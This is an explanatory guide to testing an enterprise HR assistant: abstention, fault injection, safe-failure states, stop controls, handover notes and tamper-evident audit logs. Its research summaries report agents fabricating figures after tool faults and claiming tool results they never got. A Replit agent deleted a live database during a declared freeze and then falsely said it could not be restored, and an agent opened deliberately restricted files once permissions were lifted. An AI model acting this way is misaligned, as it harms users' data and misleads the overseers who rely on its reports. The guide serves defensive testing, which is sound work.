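The rankings differ because the hallucination rate ignores every question a model gets right. A model that knows more has fewer questions left over, and those are the hardest. Fable 5.2's selective risk is only about 13%, although its hallucination rate makes it look much less reliable. A model that knew nothing and always declined would have a hallucination rate of 0%.

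Neither ranking is right for every use. Suppose a cautious model gets 40% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answers 2.4% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four times the credit for a right one. A buyer should therefore ask for the counts of right, wrong and declined questions, and apply a penalty that suits the job.

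Both benchmarks test what a model learned in training. The staff assistant, however, should decline when the documents don't contain the answer, even if the model could produce a plausible one without them.

### Deleting the passage with the answer

To test this, the tester can take a question that one passage answers and ask it twice, once with the passage in the context and once without. The section on citations used the same change to find out whether an answer depended on its source. Here the assistant passes if it answers the intact version and declines the other. As in the earlier tests, the tester should put an irrelevant passage in place of the deleted one and remove every copy of the fact. Sixty such pairs might give these results:

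| With the passage | Without it | Pairs | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers correctly | Declines | 45 | The assistant follows the evidence |
| Answers correctly | Answers anyway | 9 | It guesses or relies on memory |
| Declines | Declines | 5 | It is too cautious, or the passage is unclear |
| Declines | Answers anyway | 1 | Random variation, or a faulty test case |

The assistant answered 54 of the 60 intact questions and declined 50 of the 60 damaged ones, but it did both for only 45 pairs, so the separate scores overstate its performance. Pairing the questions also prevents an assistant from scoring well by declining anything unusual, which could happen if all the unanswerable questions in a test concerned unusual subjects.

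In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) built pairs from 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contained the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions needed it. Deleting that example should make both questions impossible to answer. By this method, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one example that was necessary to answer a question.

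Three leading models rarely abstained on the damaged puzzles, although they were instructed to if information was missing. They often still gave the right answer, and not necessarily by guessing. The method compares whole words, so a solver might recover a missing form from related words elsewhere in the puzzle. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. Majmudar and Filatova warn that deletion tests are hard to interpret when a model already knows the material.

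The staff assistant's tester can avoid most of this problem by using canary documents, such as one with an invented mileage rate of 43.7p. If the assistant still gives 43.7p after the tester deletes the passage, a copy remains in the index, a cache or the assistant's memory. If it gives another figure, it made that figure up.

### Checking whether the evidence is sufficient

Testers can also use a model to judge whether the context contains enough information for an answer, before or after the assistant writes one. Joren and colleagues proposed such a check in 2025 and called it *sufficient context*. It separates wrong answers where the model had enough information but misused it from answers where the context was insufficient and the model should have declined.

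*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this check with several others, using GPT-5.1. On questions whose contexts did not support an answer, the model declined only 5% without any check, 39% with an instruction about abstaining, and 71% with the sufficiency check. On another set, the unchecked model answered 91% of the questions correctly, but the sufficiency check caused it to decline 50%. Some of those correct answers may have come from the model's memory and not from the context, in which case the check correctly flagged the context as insufficient, but most employees would still find an assistant that declines this often useless.

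Nguyen and colleagues propose replacing the names in the question and the documents with invented ones. If a document says that someone runs Procter & Gamble, the altered version might say that Elian Voss runs an invented company. A model that reads the document should answer "Elian Voss", while a model that relies on memory may give the real name or something else. The system does this with three sets of invented names, changes the names in the answers back to the real ones, and declines if too few answers agree with the original answer. It declined 70% of the unsupported questions and only 0.5% of the questions in the set where the sufficiency check declined half.

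This method works best when the answer is a name. When the answer is a number, such as "ten days", the method only checks that it stays the same after the names change, so a system that remembered the number instead of reading it in the document would still pass. Most answers about leave and pay are numbers, so changing the figure in the document is a better test for the staff assistant.

### AbstentionBench and what followed

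AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) combined 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked context, and others had a false premise, depended on out-of-date information or asked for an opinion. The study found that training a model to reason at length can make it worse at abstaining.

Later studies suggest why reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When a task was underspecified, the models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going and often answered anyway. Versions of the same models without the reasoning training did not have this weakness. Training models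 to stop once they had established whether anything was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

The reasoning models also did worse than people on the same kinds of question. However, the people had seen examples and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which is easier than objecting to a question without being asked to.

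*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that two small Qwen3 models often answered questions that lacked necessary information. Given the price of a phone call after the sixteenth minute but not before it, a model would note that the first price was missing, make one up and calculate the bill. The models answered more than 90% of the solvable questions correctly but declined only about 47% of the unsolvable ones. Adding a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information allowed it and abstain otherwise raised the share of unsolvable questions declined to 75% for the smaller model and 79% for the larger. The models wrongly declined fewer than 1% of the solvable questions.

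Li and Gu then trained each model, using only the phone question, to behave without the instruction as it had with it. Both models now declined about 86% of the unsolvable questions, including ones about history and graduate-level science, but wrongful abstentions rose to about 3%. Training on the same question with the missing price restored brought no improvement. The models could evidently recognise a gap before the training, which changed whether they acted on it. This is a good reason to try a short instruction with the staff assistant before paying for anything more complicated.

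### Search can make declining harder

Most of these tests gave the model a fixed text, but the staff assistant searches, and a search nearly always returns something. Xie and colleagues asked their 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

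Most of the second change in the average comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. There is stronger evidence that search did not help these models recognise unanswerable questions, although it helped them a lot with answerable ones.

The retrieved text had a much larger effect on abstention. When everything the search found appeared to support some answer, six models abstained on 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When it found only text indicating that there was no answer, they abstained on 89% to 99%. Such text is rare because people seldom write down what is not known or does not exist. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind for each question, but abstention rose by less than 4 percentage points, possibly because the search ranked these documents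 too low.

A company has more control over its own collection. HR could write a page saying that the company has no sabbatical scheme or leave for moving house, and the tester could check whether the search finds it. Instructions helped more in the study. Showing the model examples of good abstentions raised the average from 50.2% to 63.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

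GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions, so the tester should ask some of the 60 unanswerable questions at the end of longer conversations, as employees will, and not only in a new window. All the models in the study are now old, and the questions came from existing benchmarks, so the exact rates won't carry over to the staff assistant.

### Thresholds and guarantees

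A confidence threshold works only if the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and a score that does this well on one set of questions may do it badly on another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models check their own answers and used the result as a confidence score. On a set of science questions, one model could answer 46% at a 10% error rate using this score, but fewer than 1% using the average probability of the words in the answer. On a set designed around common misconceptions, the self-check brought only a small improvement, and another simple score based on probabilities did better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a separate program to decide which answers to show. The program did well on one set of trivia questions, but the paper does not claim this shows that it would abstain reliably elsewhere.

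*Conformal* methods choose the threshold so that the error rate comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) notes that these methods can work with any adjustable model, even if nobody can see inside it. They need a calibration set, meaning questions with known answers that were not used to build the system.

Suppose the company wants at most 5% of all questions to receive a wrong answer, and uses the 540 questions for calibration. The calculation includes one future question and counts its answer as wrong, because nobody knows yet how the assistant will handle it. At a threshold of 50%, the assistant gave 42 wrong answers, and (42 + 1)/541 is 7.9%, which is too high. At 75% it gave 19, and (19 + 1)/541 is 3.7%, so the company can use that threshold. If each of the 541 questions is equally likely to be the future one, the chance that the future question receives a wrong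 answer is at most 5%.

This limit covers all questions, including those the assistant declines, so it does not limit selective risk. An assistant that answered one question in ten and got half of those answers wrong would meet it. The 5% limit also applies to the average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

The guarantee depends on future questions resembling the calibration set, and the calculation does not detect when the questions or their correct answers change. Experts wrote some of the company's test questions, rather than the employees who use the system. In January many people ask about the new leave year, and after a reorganisation they ask about redundancy, which the calibration set may hardly cover. If the leave policy changes, an answer that was right during calibration can become wrong while its confidence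 score stays the same.

A system can also meet an overall limit while doing badly on one subject. If contract questions are 10% of the traffic, a total error rate of 5% could mean 3% on everything else and 23% on contracts. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops methods that control risk by group. A separate limit for contracts would require enough calibration questions about them. With fewer than 19, even a perfect record can't establish a 5% limit, because the one assumed error would be more than 5% of the total.

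## Whether the system fails without causing harm

*Safe failure* means that after a component breaks, the deployment reaches a state that the company specified in advance. It differs from abstention for lack of evidence because the documents may well contain the answer, but the assistant can't reach them. The company's statement on safe failure covers only an outage of the permission service, during which the assistant must reveal no document text and file no leave request. Other components can break too, and each needs its own rule.

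### A safe state for each fault

| Fault | Example | Safe state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search timeout | The search doesn't reply within ten seconds | After at most two retries, the assistant says the search isn't working and doesn't answer from memory |
| Empty result | The search returns nothing for a question that the documents cover | It says it found nothing, not that the company has no such rule |
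| Partial result | The leave system returns 20 of an employee's 40 records | It gives no total and says the records are incomplete |
| Stale index | The last three nightly updates failed | It gives the date of the index with the answer |
| Access service unavailable | The software can't check who may read what | It shows no document text, files no request and reports the fault |
| Malformed tool reply | The leave balance arrives as "-1" | It gives no balance and reports the fault |
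| Interrupted action | The connection drops during a booking | The leave system holds one booking or none, and the employee learns which, or learns that nobody knows yet |
| Model replacement | The provider switches to a new model version | The company's software returns to the tested version or offers plain search results |

If the assistant recovers and finishes the task correctly by a permitted route, that counts as safe too.

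The assistant needs information from other components to handle some of these states. It can't detect that it received only 20 of 40 leave records unless the leave system also sends the total, and it can't give the date of the index unless the index records its last successful update. Writing the table can therefore reveal a missing field before testing.

The message should also make clear whether a fault or a rule stopped the request, because trying again later helps only with a fault. In July 2026, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistants one standard message for content that a data-loss policy blocks, partly so that users would not mistake the block for a service problem (Microsoft, 2026).

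### When to stop and when to carry on

A system *fails closed* if it refuses or stops when it can't complete a check, and *fails open* if it carries on. The permission check should fail closed, because a short wait for the travel policy does far less harm than disclosing an HR file.

Failing open is right when stopping would do more harm than continuing. Suppose an employee asks what to do about a colleague who has collapsed, and the permission service is down. The first-aid page is open to all staff, so the assistant should show it anyway. The company can keep a short list of such pages outside the permission service. It would have to add this exception to its safe-failure statement, which forbids showing any document text during an outage.

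Many components only improve the result. If the reranker breaks, the assistant can use the search's original order, and most employees won't notice. The company should still decide in advance what happens when each component fails, because otherwise the outcome will depend on a software library's default setting.

### Fault injection, step by step

*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking a component during a test to see how the whole system behaves. The tester first picks the tasks and writes down the correct result and the safe state for each. The tester then runs every task several times with nothing broken, because without that baseline, ordinary variation would look like damage from the faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model left the simulated systems in the same state only 63.3% of the time.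 The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free cases where the tool had worked.

Next, the tester puts a layer of software between the model and its tools. Normally it passes calls and replies through unchanged, but at a chosen point it delays a reply, shortens it or replaces it with an error. Kraishan's layer interfered once per run, usually early (the median was the third tool call), and let later calls work normally. The tester also has to decide whether a retry succeeds. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a retry cleared timeouts and locked databases half the time but never cleared denied permissions.

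The tester must confirm that the fault occurred, because an agent may never call the broken tool. Kraishan's "missing tool" fault took effect in only 71% of the runs meant to include it, and Kraishan left out the others. Kaynar and colleagues kept such runs, although their partial-data fault changed something in only 223 of 324. Their reported 38.3% rate of wrong or unsupported answers could therefore be as high as 56% among the affected runs.

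A tester comparing two versions of an assistant should give both the same faults at the same points. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by sharing random seeds between the systems it compares. It also gives every tool step the same chance of a fault, which makes long tasks harder. At 20% per step, the chance of at least one fault is 36% for a two-step task and 67% for a five-step task.

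After each run, the tester compares the final records with the safe state and reads what the assistant told the user. The tester also checks the trace. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the assistant had different information. For example, a later tool call may return the true figure in one run, while nothing contradicts the false figure in the other. An assistant that repeats the false figure has ignored evidence only in the first run.

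### Three rates from 200 runs

The *safe-state rate* is the share of faulted runs that end in the specified safe state. The *silent-failure rate* is the share in which the assistant stops without telling the user. The *false-success rate* is the share in which it presents a failed or incomplete task as a success.

Suppose the staff assistant's tester runs 25 tasks under each of the eight faults:

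| Fault | Safe state | Silent failure | False success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search timeout | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Empty result | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial result | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| Stale index | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Access service unavailable | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed tool reply | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Interrupted action | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Model replacement | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Total of 200 | 170 (85%) | 18 (9%) | 12 (6%) |

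The 12 false successes matter most because nobody will look for the error. An employee who gets no reply will probably ask again, while one who reads "Your leave is booked" may book a flight. Half of the 12 come from partial results, so the company should start by having the leave system send record counts.

The 85% doesn't predict how often the assistant will fail safely in use. The test gives each fault equal weight, but search timeouts may be a hundred times as common as model replacements. The 25 passes out of 25 with the access service down are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Under the company's statement, there must be zero violations when that service is down, so this fault should be tested in several hundred runs of its own.

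The system could also do damage and report it accurately, for example by booking Friday twice and saying so. This happened in none of the 200 runs, but the tester should have a separate column for it.

### What agents do when a tool breaks

Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems such as a travel-booking service and a file store. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases, but when it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. Instructing one pair of models to check each result made no measurable difference. The reasoning versions of the models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two versions recovered about equally often.

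Kaynar and colleagues measured what the agents then told the user. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine kinds of fault, and compared 2,100 final answers with the correct ones. These are the results for some of the faults:

| Fault | Wrong or unsupported answer | Correct | Reported failure or no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
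| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

In one case, the tool returned half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. To check that the tool's reply caused such errors, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

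When a persistent fault was visible, agents that retried the failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. When the data were partial or garbled, agents rarely repeated the call, apparently because nothing looked wrong.

Telling the agent never to make up data reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but didn't help when the data was partial. A monitor cut them to 10.8% overall. It combined a stronger model, which checked for errors, with ordinary code that checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in a tool's output. With partial data, the monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows is still consistent with the rows the agent received. A record count from the database would expose that error with almost no extra work.

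Two of the four agents were older Llama models, and none was among the strongest now available. DeepSeek-V4 did best, giving false answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27.2% of runs with partial data. The study's last category combines agents that reported the failure with agents that gave no answer, so readers can't calculate a silent-failure rate from its figures.

An agent can also claim a tool result without having called the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) measures this error separately. The error can occur without an injected fault, and the tester can find it by comparing each claimed action with the log of tool calls.

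### Breaking the output on purpose

Software that checks the assistant's output can miss faults. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) describe an assistant that answers investors' questions about large Korean companies. Every answer has to satisfy a set of rules, which they call a contract, and separate validators check that it does. On 30 test questions, every answer passed.

Validators that never reject anything would produce the same result, so Ahn and Kim took one valid case and made seven copies, each with one fault. The faults concerned the supporting claims, the company the answer was about, the processing record, the answer's structure, leaked internal identifiers, the source links and the time limit. Only the validator for the broken rule rejected each copy, and the original still passed.

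That shows each validator works on at least one clear violation, but it is weak evidence about subtler ones because all seven copies came from a single case. Even if the copies had been a random sample of possible faults, validators that miss about a third of faults could still have caught all seven. The validators check that an answer rests on a registered claim, but not that the claim is true.

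The same study tested three different models, and between 59 and 77 of each model's 90 answers passed every check. The checks enforced by the surrounding code, such as those for leaked identifiers and source links, passed in all 270 runs. Replacing the model in these runs therefore changed the quality of the answers without disabling those protections. The staff assistant's tester can copy the study's method by making three copies of a good answer, then deleting the citation from the first, adding another employee's staff number to the second and changing the booking date in the third.

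### Actions that can survive an interruption

Suppose the assistant sends a booking for Friday and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it sends the request again, the employee may get two bookings. If it gives up, the employee may have a booking without knowing it. An *idempotent* request solves this because it has the same effect whether the leave system receives it once or five times. The assistant attaches a unique number to the request, and if the leave system has already processed that number, it returns the original result. The tester should try cutting the connection before the request arrives, after the leave system records the booking but before it replies, and after the reply. The second cut is the most likely to cause a double booking.

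A *dry run* shows what an action would change without making the changes. For the staff assistant, it could show that Friday is a public holiday, so the request would use one day of leave instead of two. The tester should check that the real run makes exactly the changes the dry run listed.

With a *staged commit*, the system prepares all the changes and then applies them together. An employee who needs both Thursday and Friday off for a trip gets both days or neither. This is harder when the changes are in separate systems. If the assistant books leave and then sets an out-of-office message, the mail server may fail after the leave is booked.

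*Rollback* restores an earlier state. Restoring last night's copy of the whole leave database would also delete every genuine booking made today, so it is usually better to cancel the one wrong booking by its number. The assistant should save irreversible steps, such as sending an email, for last.

Limits on time, tool calls and spending stop an agent from running indefinitely, but they can also interrupt it partway through an action. Kraishan's agents could make up to 15 tool calls, and 27% of runs ended at that limit. Some of the staff assistant's tests should therefore reach the limit halfway through a booking.

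Finally, an authorised person needs a way to stop the assistant. The stop should remove the assistant's access to the leave system, because a message asking the model to stop works only if the model follows it. The tester can start a job with 20 bookings, have an HR officer stop it after the fifth, and count how many more go through. One more may go through because it had already been sent, but ten would mean the stop doesn't work.

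### The Replit database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an application with the agent and had ordered a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr reports losing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent's instructions had included eleven warnings in capital letters.

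According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. If so, this was an empty-result fault with no safe state. SaaStr doesn't explain how it established the cause, but the conditions that allowed the damage are clearer. The application used one database for both development and live data, the agent had permission to delete it, and the freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced.

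The agent then wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, and SaaStr did recover its data. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. The company's staff should therefore have recovery instructions that don't come from the assistant, and have practised using them.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, adding one-click restoration and giving the agent access to the documentation. It also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a true freeze. A tester could quickly check a freeze by giving the agent a task that requires a change, turning on the freeze and seeing whether the database rejects the command.

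### Handing the task to a person

When the assistant can't finish a task, it may pass it to a person. The note "Booking failed, please help" gives an HR officer almost no useful information. A better note would give the request, what the assistant has completed, what remains uncertain and the next step: "Employee 2214 approved leave for Thursday and Friday. Thursday is booked under number 7731. The connection dropped during Friday's booking, at 10:42, and its status is unknown. Check the leave system before booking again."

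Some evidence comes from handovers between programs. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, studied an assistant for online merchants at Shopify in which a coordinating model passes requests to specialised ones. They trained the specialised models to explain when a request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed an unsupported function or belonged with another model, and to give details. The share of requests with a correct response rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Correctly declining a request counted as a correct response, so the gain doesn't show how much the explanations themselves helped. A person may also need different information than a program does.

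The company can test the notes by giving 30 of them to HR officers who haven't seen the conversations and asking them to finish the tasks in a copy of the leave system. If the officers complete 22 tasks correctly, have to ask the employee again in five cases and take a wrong action in three, the notes were sufficient 73% of the time. The three wrong actions need attention first, because a note that leads an officer to book Friday twice is worse than one that is obviously incomplete.

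Other officers should do the same tasks with the full conversation and log. If they complete 29 correctly, the notes are leaving out information that the assistant had. If they also complete only 22, rewriting the notes won't help. The test should also include a Friday evening handover, because even a good note doesn't help if nobody reads it before Monday.

### Microsoft's draft code and the price of stopping

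In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI*, reports that the code's overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI. Microsoft was not yet training its models on the draft, and planned to publish a revision towards the end of the year and use it from 2027. The draft therefore states Microsoft's intentions and is not evidence of how any model behaves.

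An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows why such a rule might be needed. When a file's permissions made it unreadable, their test normally prevented agents from changing them. After the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers count this as successful recovery, which is fair if the permissions are broken. But if HR has restricted a file on purpose, an agent that opens it has bypassed the access control. A test that rewards only finished tasks would give that agent a higher score than one that stopped.

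It is difficult to tell a workaround from a sensible alternative. If the search is down and the assistant finds the leave policy through the ordinary document menu, it has solved the problem within the employee's access rights. A model that stopped at every obstacle would be safe but not very useful. The company can list the permitted alternatives for each fault and have software block the rest, so that the model doesn't have to judge what is allowed.

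Needless stops create work that a safe-state rate doesn't measure. Suppose an extra check wrongly stops 2% of 10,000 valid leave requests a year, and each stop takes ten minutes to sort out. That adds about 33 hours of work a year. If the check prevents five wrong bookings that would each take an hour to correct, it creates more work than it saves. The same number of stops would be easy to justify if the check prevented even one disclosure of a disciplinary file. The tester should therefore measure needless stops on runs with no fault and report them beside the three rates.

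Kaynar and colleagues' monitor had a similar trade-off. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced false answers by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct answers by 5.7 points. Under the scoring rule for abstentions, the monitor is worth using with that model only if the penalty for a false answer is above about 0.83. Most questions about pay or leave would meet that condition.

Sometimes a simpler method can take over so that the system doesn't have to stop. Ahn and Kim compared two ways of handling answers that broke their rules, with 120 runs of each. With a separate filter that could edit or refuse answers, 88 answers were useful. The filter refused 4 of the 90 runs with ordinary questions and blocked 28 of the 30 with questions designed to provoke a violation. Their own system replaced a faulty answer with one that ordinary code assembled from approved claims, and all 120 answers were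 useful. Neither method let a violation reach the reader.

The replacement worked because the system had only 113 approved claims and a fixed form of answer. The staff assistant couldn't do this for every question about 20,000 documents, but it could for the most common ones, such as the number of days of carer's leave. For the rest, it could link to the relevant policy if the permission check still works.

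## Whether the records let someone reconstruct what happened

According to the company's last statement, the log shows who made each request, what the assistant retrieved, which rules ran and what the assistant answered or did. Suppose an employee complains in March that the assistant misstated their leave entitlement in November. By March the company may have changed the policy, the prompt and the model, so an investigator can't learn much by asking the assistant again and needs the log instead.

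### A transcript and an audit record

ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, uses the word "transcript" for a stored record of questions and answers, which many teams mistake for an audit trail. In its example, an internal assistant answers a question about executive pay using data that the asker had no right to see. The transcript includes the question, the answer and the time, but not what the assistant retrieved, whether the asker was allowed to read it, or whether any policy check ran. Because the answer may be accurate, a reader could easily miss the failure.

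An *audit record* is the stored trace of a request, including these missing steps. For the employee who asked about carer's leave and wanted Thursday and Friday off, it could look like this:

| Part | Entry | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Number 48213, Monday 9 November 2026, 10:14:07 | When did this happen? |
| Identity | Employee 3051, role "employee", from the login system | Who asked, and with what rights? |
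| Question | The employee's words, and the search terms "carer's leave entitlement" | What did the assistant search for? |
| Versions | Model and settings, prompt version 14, index of 9 November, access rules version 7 | Which configuration was running? |
| Retrieval | Ten passages, including section 3 of the carer's leave policy, 2026 version | What did the search find? |
| Access decisions | Seven passages allowed, three from HR case files refused under rule HR-2 | Did the check run, and what did it withhold? |
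| Context | The exact text, in a separate store | What did the model receive? |
| Answer | "You can take ten days a year", citing section 3, unchanged by any filter | What did the employee see? |
| Approval | Carer's leave on 12 and 13 November, approved by employee 3051 at 10:15:31 | Who agreed to exactly what? |
| Tool call | Request for those two days; the leave system replied "created", number 7802 | What did the assistant do? |
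| Integrity | The previous record's hash and this record's hash | Has anyone changed the record since? |

The software would probably write this as several events that share the request number, because minutes can pass between the answer and the booking.

With this record, the investigator in March can see that the assistant used the 2026 policy and gave the figure in section 3. If the record listed the 2024 version instead, the fault would probably be in the index or the search.

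Some products already record much of this. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants list each file the assistant accessed, the file's sensitivity label, any policy that blocked access, and the model's name and version. They don't identify passages within a file, and they list messages by number without including the text, so an investigator has to find the wording elsewhere.

The record of a request doesn't show why prompt version 14 was in use. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that the log should also contain human decisions, such as who approved a new version, who waived a control and on what conditions. In one of their invented cases, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the complaint arrives months later. The bank needs to know which model version was running,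 which prompt templates were active, and whether anybody had made an emergency fix. They say organisations often have this information, but in configuration files, deployment logs and email threads that are hard to combine into one timeline.

### Seeding 500 events

*Coverage* is the share of events that appear in the log, and *completeness* is the share that appear with every required field filled. A tester can't measure either one from the log alone, because a missing event leaves nothing to count. Instead, the tester lists 500 actions and the record each should produce, performs the actions from test accounts, waits for the log to update, and compares it with the list.

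Suppose the results for the staff assistant are these:

| Event | Seeded | In the log | With all fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Question declined | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave request filed | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Passage refused by the access rules | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Request that ended in an error | 40 | 34 | 32 |
| Change to the prompt or access rules | 20 | 20 | 20 |
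| Total | 500 | 494 | 490 |

Coverage is 494/500, or 98.8%, and completeness is 490/500, or 98.0%. The tester should divide by 500 both times. Dividing 490 by the 494 logged events would raise completeness to 99.2%, but only by leaving out the six missing events.

The company requires a record of every request, so the assistant fails this test. The table shows that all six missing events were requests that ended in an error, and that 15% of requests ending in an error left no record. People investigate failed requests more often than successful ones, so this gap is worse than it looks from the overall 98.8%. A likely cause is that the software writes the record as its last step and never reaches that step after a crash. Writing one record when a request arrives and another when it ends would at least show that the request had started.

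A field can be filled in and still be wrong. If the assistant searches with its own account, the log might record that account as the user for every request. All 500 identity fields would be filled, but they would not identify who made the request. The tester knows which account carried out each action, so the comparison should check that the values are correct as well as present.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

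Datadog, a monitoring and security company, ran a small version of this test on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative events that the product logs. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how Datadog created an agent in August 2025, changed several of its settings, shared it and published it, then searched the audit log. After 30 minutes, only two kinds of event had appeared. Datadog waited 24 hours in case logging was delayed, but four documented event types were still missing.

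Microsoft repaired the logging, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four types appeared. When Datadog retested in November, two were missing again. Those two were still appearing inconsistently in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth mismatch, which Microsoft resolved by correcting its documentation, since the product was logging as intended.

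The company should repeat the staff assistant's seeded events regularly, because a successful test can become outdated within weeks. The tester should also try each event type several times, in case logging is intermittent. If the software records a certain event only half the time, a single try has an even chance of missing the fault, but ten tries would miss it only about once in 1,000 tests.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit events could omit the file used to produce an answer until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025.

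### Comparing the log with one the assistant doesn't write

Seeded events cover only the cases the tester thought of. To check real traffic, the tester can compare the audit log with another system's log. The leave system records each request and the account that filed it, and every request from the assistant should match one audit record.

Suppose that in November the leave system lists 412 requests from the assistant and the audit log lists 409. Matching them by request number shows that 407 appear in both lists, five only in the leave system and two only in the audit log. The five are actions with no audit record. The two may be bookings that the assistant reported but never made, or bookings that the leave system lost. Comparing only the totals would have shown a difference of three instead of seven mismatches, because the two requests missing from the leave system offset two of the five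 missing from the audit log.

Most steps are also recorded somewhere outside the audit log, so the records can be compared. The file store may log each document the assistant opens, and the model provider's usage figures count calls to the model. These records are less detailed than the audit log, but a large difference between them in the number of calls still needs an explanation. The comparison is weaker if the same software writes both records, because one fault could remove an event from both.

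### A hash chain on three records

*Integrity* means that any change to the records can be detected. A common method uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, even a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make different data with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a hash of 64 characters.

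In a *hash chain*, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i),

where H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. *VCT* (2026), which applies the method to chat transcripts, credits Schneier and Kelsey with an early audit log based on such chains. Here are three records with invented hashes, shortened to four characters:

| Record | Content | Hash |
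| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Employee 3051 asks about carer's leave | h_1 = H(h_0, record_1) = 5e1c |
| 2 | The access check refuses three passages | h_2 = H(5e1c, record_2) = a94f |
| 3 | The assistant books 12 and 13 November | h_3 = H(a94f, record_3) = 27d0 |

Suppose somebody later edits record 2 to show that the check refused no passages. Verification software recalculates the hash of record 2 and gets, say, c3b8, which doesn't match the stored a94f. If the person also replaces a94f with c3b8, record 2 passes, but record 3 fails because its hash was calculated using a94f. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every hash from record 2 onwards.

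Someone with full control of the log can alter an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on, since the hash function isn't secret. The chain would still verify. A copy of the latest hash kept somewhere that person can't change would expose the alteration. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, suggests storage that prevents overwriting or a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) puts the copies on a blockchain. For the staff assistant, sending the hash to the company's external auditor every night would probably be enough.

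| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and a later outside copy of the hash |
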